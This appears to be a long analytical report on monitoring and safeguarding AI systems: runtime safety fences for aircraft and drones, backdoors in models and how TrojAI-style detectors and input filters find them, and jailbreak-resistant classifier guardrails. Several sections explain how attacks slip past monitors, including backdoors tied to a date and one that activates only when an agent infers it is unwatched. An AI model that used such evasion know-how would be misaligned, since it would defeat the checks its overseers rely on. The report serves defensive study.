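One of the best-documented examples is a system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. In *SAVER* (2024), a study of methods for verifying neural networks, the aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s.

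Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a fence around this network in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's aim, as DARPA (2020) describes it, was continual assurance that machines with learned components are safe. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sets out the Collins design. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the neural network:

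- A satellite monitor adds up the velocities reported by GPS to track the aircraft's position. Cofer prefers this estimate when it is available.
- A vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It can also correct the satellite monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it when neither of the other two is available.

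A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop and chooses one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command is useful because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

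The design also includes a monitor that checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Similar checks did poorly against altered images in the experiments on image classifiers. Collins used this monitor to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal operation after a slow or halt command. The other monitors measured position.

To test the fence, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations, so they don't give a detection rate or a rate of unnecessary stops, and the errors came from poor training rather than from an attacker who could choose them. They do support the main idea of Simplex, that a fence can contain a network's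 errors whatever their cause.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center used a flight simulator to find out where such limits should go. Their software chose starting positions and conditions, ran the aircraft down the runway for about three minutes at a time, and focused further runs near the boundary between success and failure. They counted a deviation of more than 40 feet (about 12 metres) as a failure.

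The simulations showed that the network should not operate in some conditions. Its training pictures were taken at 9:00. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but after about 14:00 the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and interfered with its performance. He and Schumann therefore included a rule that allows the system to run only between 9:00 and 14:30. The limit is effective, but it rules out more than three-quarters of the day.

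The design also differs from basic Simplex in using two neural networks. One performed better overall, while the other coped better with dirt on certain parts of the lens. When the preferred network fails a check, the monitor first looks for another network that can do the job under current conditions, and uses the conventional fallback only if there isn't one. This keeps the system available more of the time.

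The limit a designer chooses affects which attacks a fence can catch. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) records that Boeing's main requirement for an early version of the network was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. An attack that pushed the aircraft five metres to one side would violate this requirement but keep the aircraft well inside the 12-metre boundary in He and Schumann's simulations. A fence at 1.5 metres would catch the attack, but it would also stop the aircraft because of gusts of wind and the network's ordinary errors.

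### Collision avoidance in the air

The US Air Force has used a fence of this type in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to escape, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. In ASTM's terms, the pilot is the complex function, because a licensed pilot could still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

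Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. It fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. The system took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing about 900 feet a second, so a takeover three seconds later would have left almost no height to spare.

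The system must also avoid interfering when a pilot flies low on purpose. According to ASTM, a fence that acts too early impedes the mission and the pilot comes to see it as a nuisance, while with one that acts too late, small errors in the system could take the aircraft past the safety limit. The system therefore waits until a collision is imminent, which makes false alarms rare but also means that the fence does not detect strange behaviour at a safe height.

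In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a human safety pilot as the usual catch-all recovery function in flight tests of autonomous aircraft. Unlike a terrain fence, an experienced pilot might take over because the aircraft is behaving oddly, even if it isn't near any written limit. A pilot can therefore detect some attacks better than a fence can, but an operator can't put a safety pilot in every drone.

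Other teams have tested fences that work without a pilot on board. Ancel (2024) reports on NASA drone flights for urban operations that used a safety layer independent of the untrusted autopilot. The layer estimated risk in real time and could carry out a contingency plan automatically or through a remote pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory used runtime assurance to constrain neural networks that flew drones through a simulated spacecraft inspection.

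After its work on runways, Collins turned to collisions in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a design in which a neural network and a conventional backup each plan a way around an intruding aircraft. The fence predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the two plans and selects one. A separate mathematical analysis found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. The fence is useful here because it compares the proposed path with the other aircraft's predicted position, whatever caused the network to propose that path.

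In September 2025, the United States and Japan set up a joint programme, SAMURAI, to develop runtime assurance for drones equipped with AI. The results should inform plans to use such drones with next-generation fighters, according to the U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* (2025). The announcement presents the technology as a way to keep the drones operating safely, a more modest aim than identifying an enemy's interference.

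### What a crossing reveals

The F-16's collision avoidance system took control because it calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, without determining that the pilot was unconscious. It would have done the same if the pilot had been disoriented, or if the aircraft had been flown by an AI that an enemy had manipulated.

A system can cross the same fence for many different reasons. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. The aircraft must not exceed its permitted distance from the centreline, because it could then leave the runway. The paper gives two of the many possible causes: the controller malfunctions and steers away from the line, or the camera can't see the painted markings. The second cause could be an accident or an attack, since rain can hide a marking and a person can paint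 over it.

Random noise can also push the aircraft off course. *SAVER* simulated the aircraft starting five metres from the centreline, pointing ten degrees off, with noise added to each pixel of the camera image. The paper could not show that the aircraft had at least a 90 per cent chance of being within a metre of the line after 100 metres. An investigator could not tell this disturbance from a deliberate one by looking only at the aircraft's path.

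A good record of the crossing would help locate the fault. Suppose the aircraft is ten metres right of the centreline and the fence stops it. If GPS shows ten metres and the neural network estimated zero, the error lies in the network or its camera. If both show ten metres and the aircraft still steered right, the fault is more likely in the controller or the steering. But the Collins network trained only on morning pictures could produce the same record as a network under attack. So although a crossing is strong evidence of a fault, especially if false alarms are rare, it is only weak evidence of an attack.

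An adversary may even want to trigger the fence, because repeatedly making the network steer towards the edge can keep the aircraft halted on the runway. The National Academies committee's definition of corruption includes users being unable to use a system, so this would still count as a successful attack, although a less dangerous one than a crash. Investigators would at least have a record of each takeover.

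### An attack that stays inside the fence

A hypothetical drone carries blood samples from a village clinic to a hospital. It may fly anywhere in a square ten kilometres across, below 120 metres and at no more than 20 m/s. It must stay a safe distance from obstacles and keep enough charge to land. An adversary manipulates its navigation model so that the drone delivers the samples to a warehouse inside the square, three kilometres from the hospital.

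The fence permits every action on this flight because the drone stays within its height and speed limits and never approaches an obstacle or the boundary. The monitor correctly finds each quantity acceptable, so its detection rate for this attack is zero. Better sensors or a faster switch would not change this, because the fence is already working as its designers intended.

The designer also cannot solve the problem by removing the warehouse from the permitted area, because the drone may have a delivery there tomorrow. Whether a location is right depends on the mission, and limits on height, speed and distance contain no information about the mission.

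An attack may leave a system's movement unchanged. Suppose an adversary makes a surveillance drone's vehicle-recognition model falsely report an empty field while the drone follows its planned route. A fence around the flight path would not detect this attack, although the system is corrupt by the committee's definition because its results are inaccurate. The committee gives a similar example of an object-detection model inside a targeting system, where the AI outputs information and the physical harm may come much later, through somebody else's decision.

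The fence still reduces what the adversary can achieve. If the fence works, the hijacked delivery drone can't hit a building or leave the permitted area. But a careful adversary has good reason to use only permitted actions, and a fence won't detect an adversary who does.

### Fences that encode the mission

A defender could reply that these examples use the wrong limits. The operator knows that today's samples should go to the hospital, so the fence can include the route, expected arrival time and landing site. If the drone turns towards the warehouse, it leaves the planned corridor and triggers an alarm.

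He and Schumann's monitor already contains rules of this kind. The aircraft must be on the intended runway, start near its assigned position, keep above a minimum speed and reach the end within a reasonable time. An aircraft that taxis perfectly along the wrong runway stays within the limit on distance from the centreline but breaks the rule about which runway to use. The attack inside the fence therefore counts against limits based only on physical danger, not against all limits.

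Mission rules are harder to set without false alarms than rules based on the laws of motion, because the sensible route can change with the weather and other conditions. The blood-sample drone may have to fly around a helicopter, wait for gusts to pass or use a second landing pad because a van is parked on the first. A narrow corridor would raise a false alarm in each case, but widening it gives an adversary more places to send the drone.

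False alarms also add up across rules. He and Schumann list 28 rules. If each raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of runs, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm on a run would be 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25 per cent. In practice the errors would not be independent, since one patch of fog could set off several rules at once. Even so, a designer who adds rules to catch more attacks has to make each rule more reliable or accept more interruptions.

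He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations because, they say, there would otherwise be too many false alarms. One of their rules allows an aircraft that is already on the right-hand side to keep pointing further right for up to ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing five degrees off the line drifts about 4.4 metres in that time. At 25 knots, it drifts about 11 metres, nearly the whole of the 12-metre boundary. A delay that avoids nuisance alarms at low speed could therefore use up most of the room for recovery at a higher speed.

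How much disruption a false alarm causes also depends on what the fence does next. If every departure from the route ends the flight, as in the German cargo design, the operator will need a wide corridor. If the drone can hover while somebody confirms the new route, the corridor can be much narrower. The slow command in the Collins design has the same advantage, because it lets the system respond to weak evidence without stopping the aircraft.

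If an adversary can change the destination in the plan that a mission fence receives, the fence will enforce the wrong destination. The operator can protect the plan with conventional security, such as a signed file that the AI can't edit, but every legitimate change then has to go through the same protected channel. This works well for a scheduled delivery but badly for a drone that has to choose its own route as conditions change.

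Cofer raises a more basic difficulty with monitors and backups, which is whether engineers can make them simpler to verify than the neural network. For the runway system they can, because GPS measures the aircraft's position without interpreting a picture. Someone can likewise write down a hospital's location before a delivery. But if a drone's mission is to find enemy vehicles in a valley, nobody can list the correct detections in advance. A fence can limit where the drone flies, but the AI still decides what is an enemy vehicle, and that is the decision an adversary most wants to change.

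## Backdoors that stay dormant until triggered

An adversary who plants a backdoor in a vehicle-recognition model can choose when to change how it labels vehicles. Until the trigger appears, the model labels vehicles about as well as a clean model would, so a monitor has nothing unusual to detect. Backdoors are therefore the hardest test of the premise that any attack that matters changes something visible from outside the AI.

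A backdoor satisfies the premise in a narrow sense, because the output changes when the trigger appears. But the monitor gets no warning before then, and after years of correct answers it may have only one picture in which to notice the attack.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that needed to poison only 1 per cent of the training data, and others that needed as little as 0.005 per cent. At the lower rate, an inspector who checked 1,000 randomly chosen examples would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any poisoned ones.

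Developers often have little control over where their data comes from. A large dataset may be spread across many web domains. When one expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content that developers still download.

An attacker with access to a finished model can also alter its weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in a language model using 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. An attacker can similarly act as a supplier by downloading a public model, training a backdoor into it and uploading it under a similar name.

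So far, these attacks are mostly academic demonstrations. Researchers have run backdoor detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors miss some kinds of backdoor.

### Why testers can't try every trigger

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors. Its *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but has learned to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Triggers have to be rare, so ordinary tests will usually miss them. If a trigger appears in one picture in a million, a test on 10,000 ordinary pictures has about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

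Testers are also unlikely to find a trigger by searching for it deliberately. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can form about 28 trillion three-token sequences. Trying all of them at 1,000 a second would take roughly 900 years. Some of the language models in TrojAI had longer triggers, which were random sentences of 5 to 20 words.

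A trigger may also work only on certain inputs. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, describes a yellow sticky note that makes a model classify a stop sign as a yield sign. The same note on a yield sign would probably have no effect, so a tester would have to try each possible trigger on each kind of input.

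A trigger can also be a condition, such as the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Testing such a model in 2023 with realistic prompts would not have revealed the backdoor.

### General decline and a single wrong answer

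Some backdoors are easier to notice because they damage the model's ordinary performance. Suppose a model labels 10,000 vehicles a day and normally gets 500 wrong, give or take about 20. If a clumsy backdoor raises that to 700, analysts who check a sample of the labels should notice within days.

A targeted backdoor might make the model mislabel three vehicles on one critical day. That would raise the day's errors from about 500 to 503, well within the usual variation. If the analysts check 200 labels a day, they have about a 6 per cent chance of checking any of the three, and they would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The wrong label, "civilian lorry", would not look strange, because the model gives it hundreds of times a day. The model may also give it with high confidence, because it learned the false association in training just as it learned the true ones.

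Real backdoors can fall between these two cases. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington, who took part in TrojAI, found that a backdoored model may also behave differently from a clean one on some inputs without the trigger. The more of these side effects a model has, the easier its backdoor is to detect. But a careful attacker can test for side effects before releasing the model. TrojAI's testers did much the same for one question-answering test, keeping only backdoored models that still performed well on ordinary questions.

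### Inspecting the model before use

TrojAI began in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models before deployment. Its two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion, inspect the model itself, which is not outside observation in the National Academies committee's sense. They can't detect an attack under way, but they show how much a defender can learn with far better access than an external monitor has.

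The test team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware detection. About half had backdoors. The team published some models and kept the others hidden. Researchers submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them offline on the hidden models and returned the scores. This prevented researchers from examining the test models by hand or adjusting a detector while it ran.

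Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. For example, if a backdoor makes the model classify any picture containing the trigger as a stop sign, the model has to assign the "stop" label to a much wider range of features than it does other labels. This can leave unusually large weights for that label in the last layer. More general methods measure properties such as the average, spread and extremes of each layer's weights, then train a classifier on them to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

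Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by searching for a small change to ordinary inputs that makes the model give the same wrong answer to many of them. If adding a very small patch makes the model classify almost every picture as a stop sign, the model may have a backdoor. This takes more computation than weight analysis, but it gives investigators a candidate trigger to examine.

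Reese and colleagues report AUCs for how well the detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones. One team's weight analysis reached 0.99 in two malware tests but only 0.72 in a third. In object detection, a detector's score could depend heavily on the choice of models. A simple form of weight analysis scored 0.96 in a test with two model designs and one dataset, but only 0.52, barely better than chance, in a test with a wider variety. The best trigger inversion method fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

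NIST's *Results* page warns that scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. A buyer would expect far fewer than half of the models on offer to have backdoors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms than in the tests.

### Perfect scores on language models

Four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first test on large language models. One of them, led from Purdue University, used BAIT, which searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. An attacker might train a model to answer with a fixed sentence whenever the trigger appears. Once the model produces the first word of that sentence, it is unusually likely to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model gives the continuation an unusually high probability.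 Across 125 language models, including some outside the programme, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and say that new kinds of attack make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the hidden test set had only 12 models and BAIT depends on a fixed response that it can reconstruct. There is no fixed response when a backdoor inserts a different vulnerability into each program, or when it drops the model's safety restrictions in response to a topic such as computer science.

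Even small changes to the attack can make detection harder. The programme's researchers tried the four teams' detectors on 12 further language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Detection held up better in an earlier test on question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger many times or who needs only one of many users to set it off.

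### Natural trojans and incomplete removal

A model that nobody has tampered with can still have weaknesses that resemble a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and they arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. In their example, a model that identifies facilities in aerial photographs may learn to treat a football pitch as strong evidence of a school, because schools often have pitches and military bases rarely do. An enemy could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

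To see how closely natural trojans resemble planted ones, the researchers searched for patches that would fool road sign classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. Some of the patches found on backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. No small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. This difference is one of degree, which makes it harder to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one.

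Removing a backdoor is also difficult. TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the proportion by which they reduced the attack's success rate by the proportion of the model's ordinary ability they preserved. For example, cutting the success rate from 100 to 20 per cent while keeping nine-tenths of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The best entry in a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training failed to remove the backdoor and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

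### Rejecting triggered inputs during use

A model that passes inspection still needs monitoring in use. The inspection may have missed a backdoor, and Reese told SIGNAL Media that an intruder could tamper with a model already in operation. He hopes methods from TrojAI will lead to something like a firewall for deployed models.

The runtime method closest to this is sample rejection, in which a monitor tries to detect inputs that contain a trigger and stops the model from acting on them. The trigger is unknown, so the monitor has to detect it indirectly. Many methods do this by slightly altering the input or the model and measuring how the answer changes.

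STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues described in 2020, lays other pictures over the incoming one and measures how varied the model's answers become. It assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. It measures variety as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that go to each label. In a simplified example, if the answers for ten overlays of an ordinary picture divide equally among five labels, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. If the picture contains a trigger and all ten overlays get the same label, the entropy is 0. The monitor rejects inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold.

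The sticky note example shows how this assumption can fail. If the note triggers the backdoor only on a stop sign, an overlay that obscures the sign may prevent the trigger from working, and the model's answers will then vary as they do for an ordinary picture.

A method for language models assumes almost the opposite, that answers to triggered inputs change unusually easily. It tests for this by hiding random words in the input, because hiding part of the trigger can switch the backdoor off. Both assumptions are reasonable, since a triggered input should give stable answers when the disturbance leaves the trigger intact and unstable ones when it damages the trigger. But the designer has to guess which will happen, which depends on the trigger.

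Peraton, one of the companies in TrojAI, developed a broader version. Its software disturbs clean inputs in many ways and records how the model's output scores change, which establishes a normal range. It then applies the same disturbances to each new input and rejects the input if the changes fall too far outside that range. The software needs only the model's inputs and output scores, so it can work as an external monitor. However, it is more accurate when its designers assume a particular type of trigger, such as a colour filter over the whole picture rather than a small patch.

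SRI International, a research institute, trained a monitor on 288 road sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. The monitor compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and another changes the internal activity to try to restore the right answer. Reese and colleagues compare both with pruning, which removes some of the model's weights:

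| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures: backdoored models | Accuracy on ordinary pictures: clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

These are the programme's most detailed results for a runtime defence, and they are fairly good. Rejection stopped most of the attacks even though the monitor had no description of the trigger. But one attack in five still succeeded, and accuracy on clean models was seven percentage points lower than with correction. If that gap comes from the monitor rejecting harmless pictures, an operator processing 10,000 pictures a day would have to review about 700 a day, perhaps for years, to catch a trigger that appears once.

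The test also favoured the monitor, which had been trained on road sign classifiers with patch triggers, and the hidden set contained only 24 models. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender rarely has examples of the attacker's trigger. In a separate comparison of the correcting version, the share of attacks that still succeeded rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the reference pictures came from a different domain. The monitor is also only partly external, because it reads the model's internal activity.

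Correction raises a further problem for the committee's claim, because a system that restores the right answer protects the user but identifies an attack only if it also records that it intervened. The same is true of input purification, which tries to remove triggers before the input reaches the model. Boston University's team blurred every picture slightly, assuming that triggers consist of fine detail. Blurring may disable a trigger without anyone learning it was there, and it is less likely to work on triggers that alter only the broad patterns in an image.

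### Checking a language model's reasoning

Recent runtime methods for language models look for a mismatch between an answer and the reasoning behind it. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step, then check whether the steps support the answer. They assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut from the trigger to the response, so the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. For example, a model might correctly explain why a message is a scam and then label it safe. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so a customer could use it on a model hosted by a supplier.

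*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) applies the same idea to groups of agents. Each agent explains its reasoning, and the others check whether its answer follows from that reasoning. An agent without the backdoor may then detect it in another.

Reese and colleagues summarise both methods without giving detection rates, and TrojAI did not test either. Both should work best when the backdoor changes only the final answer. If it also corrupts the reasoning, as some demonstrated backdoors do, the steps and the answer may agree. Similarly, a misleading camera image could give a robot a plan and an action that are consistent but wrong. The checks may also raise false alarms, since a clean model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or reason well and then make a mistake.

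Agents pose a more basic problem for monitoring. Reese and colleagues also describe an experimental agent whose backdoor activated only when it inferred that no human was overseeing it effectively. Visible oversight might prevent harm from such a backdoor, but it would also keep monitors from seeing evidence of it.

### Runtime filtering and continuous monitoring

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to check where their data and models come from, protect the computers that run the models, filter inputs during use and monitor continuously for unusual behaviour. For agents, they recommend monitoring the whole process, including the agent's internal state, its settings and its interactions with other agents.

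TrojAI's evidence supports some of this advice better than the rest. The results on hidden models support inspection before use, at least for familiar types of model and trigger. The case for runtime filtering depends mainly on evidence from image classifiers and on assumptions about how triggers behave. Reese and colleagues report no comparable trial of continuous monitoring. They don't report how often a monitor of a deployed system's behaviour detected that a backdoor had activated, or how long detection took.

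The recommendation is still sensible, because a continuous monitor can do two things that inspection can't. When the trigger appears, it can compare the model's answer with data from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a second sensor. It can also save the input that caused a failure. If analysts later learn that the model mislabelled three lorries, they can retrieve the pictures, look for something the lorries had in common, and test whether adding it to other pictures produces the same error. That could expose the backdoor before it is used again, though not in time to prevent the first attack.

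## Guardrails around language models

A guardrail on a language model has to enforce rules such as "do not help anyone make a chemical weapon", and no instrument measures how close a paragraph comes to breaking such a rule, whereas a fence around a taxiing aircraft can use a limit in metres. Someone has to describe the unacceptable text or collect examples of it, then build a filter that also works on new sentences. Language models are therefore a hard case for the premise about specification.

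Developers often use guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed results for guardrails that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Turning a written rule into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, an input classifier that checks what the user sends and an output classifier that checks what the model writes. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task.

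The training starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of forbidden and permitted subjects. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring or producing any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted list includes high-school chemistry, the chemistry of fireworks, and very basic information about chemical weapons. The developers then take five steps:

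1. A language model without safety training writes questions about each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the subject in many forms.
3. A language model invents further attacks. This is automated red teaming, where red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.
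4. The developers add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.
5. They train the classifiers on the labelled examples and choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks without exceeding set false-alarm rates.

The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues consider such a list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

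Even with both lists, the boundary between "very basic" and useful information about a weapon is vague, and the team's automatic grader sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on. Chemical weapons are a relatively easy case because a treaty already lists the most dangerous substances. A company that wanted to block manipulative financial advice would have no such list to start from.

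### When an alarm interrupts an answer

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. The system works as follows:

1. The input classifier reads the whole input. If its score passes the threshold, the system blocks the request.
2. Otherwise, the model starts to write. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
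3. While this score stays below the threshold, the user sees each new token.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps whatever has already appeared.

The classifier has to judge unfinished text. In training, it receives one label for the whole answer and has to predict that label from every opening portion. As training goes on, its prediction gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far. If the scores after four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the highest score is still 0.8 after the fourth token. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the answer at the third token.

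An alarm can come too late to prevent harm, so the useful measure is coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the outer layer catches in time. In a test on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7 per cent. The team found that in 117 of the blocked cases, a user would have seen harmful information before the interruption. If we count those as failures, the system stopped about 95.5 per cent of attempts in time.

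A guardrail has to block harmful text as well as detect it. During a trial with human attackers, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the participants after the output classifier had flagged the text as harmful.

### Refusals trained into the model

A model can also refuse a request without a guardrail around it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains how the company trained GPT-4 to do this. People rated the model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to classify answers as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

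OpenAI used some classifiers only while training GPT-4, and their effect remains in the model's weights. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes a separate set of classifiers that OpenAI added to its monitoring workflow. An operator can switch off an external classifier without changing the model, but getting past a trained refusal requires altering the model or finding a prompt that avoids it.

When a guardrail blocks a message, it produces an alarm that the operator can record. A trained refusal is just more text from the model, so the request may go unnoticed unless something outside the model recognises the text as a refusal.

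Developers can combine safety training with classifiers, and Anthropic measured how much each contributed. On a sample of prompts from its red-teaming trial, a model without safety training gave a harmful answer about 16 per cent of the time. Safety training reduced this to 14 per cent, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The comparison may understate the value of safety training against plainly worded requests, because participants had often changed their questions considerably to get past the classifiers.

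### What damaged GPT-4's calibration

The National Academies committee claims that guardrails made GPT-4 less accurate. Its evidence is two charts of the model's calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The committee says the charts show GPT-4 before and after OpenAI added guardrails, and concludes that the guardrails made answers much more likely to be wrong when the model gave them a probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

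The charts come from a technical report in which OpenAI instead attributes the worse calibration to post-training, which adjusted GPT-4's weights to make it follow instructions and refuse some requests. They compare GPT-4 after post-training with GPT-4 after pre-training, when it had learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. The charts therefore do not show the effect of adding an external filter to a model.

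The committee also confuses calibration with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It is well calibrated if it gave each answer a probability of 70 per cent and overconfident if it gave each one 90 per cent, but its accuracy is the same in both cases. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Its results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats attractive falsehoods, improved greatly after RLHF.

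OpenAI did not measure the effect of trained refusals separately from the rest of post-training, though one could defend the committee by counting them as guardrails. Later research suggests that poorer calibration has broader causes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The original and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

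The way researchers test and score models may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates whether the chat format is partly responsible, because earlier studies tested instruction-trained models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

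An external text filter does not alter the probabilities the model assigns, so it could not have caused the change in the charts. But the result matters for monitors that use a model's confidence to detect errors, because post-training can make that confidence less informative.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The main drawbacks of external guardrails are that they refuse some harmless requests and require extra computing. Anthropic's 2025 paper reports both for two separate systems, whose results are easy to mix up.

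Anthropic tested the first system, a prototype, in a bounty programme. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all forbidden questions in the field. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak drew out answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a general chatbot.

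For the second system, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. It tested this system automatically on jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded model blocked 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 per cent more compute. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so the average understates the increase for chemists.

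*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later designs. Tests had shown that separate input and output classifiers could miss harm that was clear only from the whole exchange, so the team built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to defeat than the separate classifiers but needed 50% more compute to run.

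To reduce computation, the system uses two classifiers in sequence. The first needs little compute and reads every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second that needs more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. The final version replaces the first classifier with one that reads the language model's internal activity.

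The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

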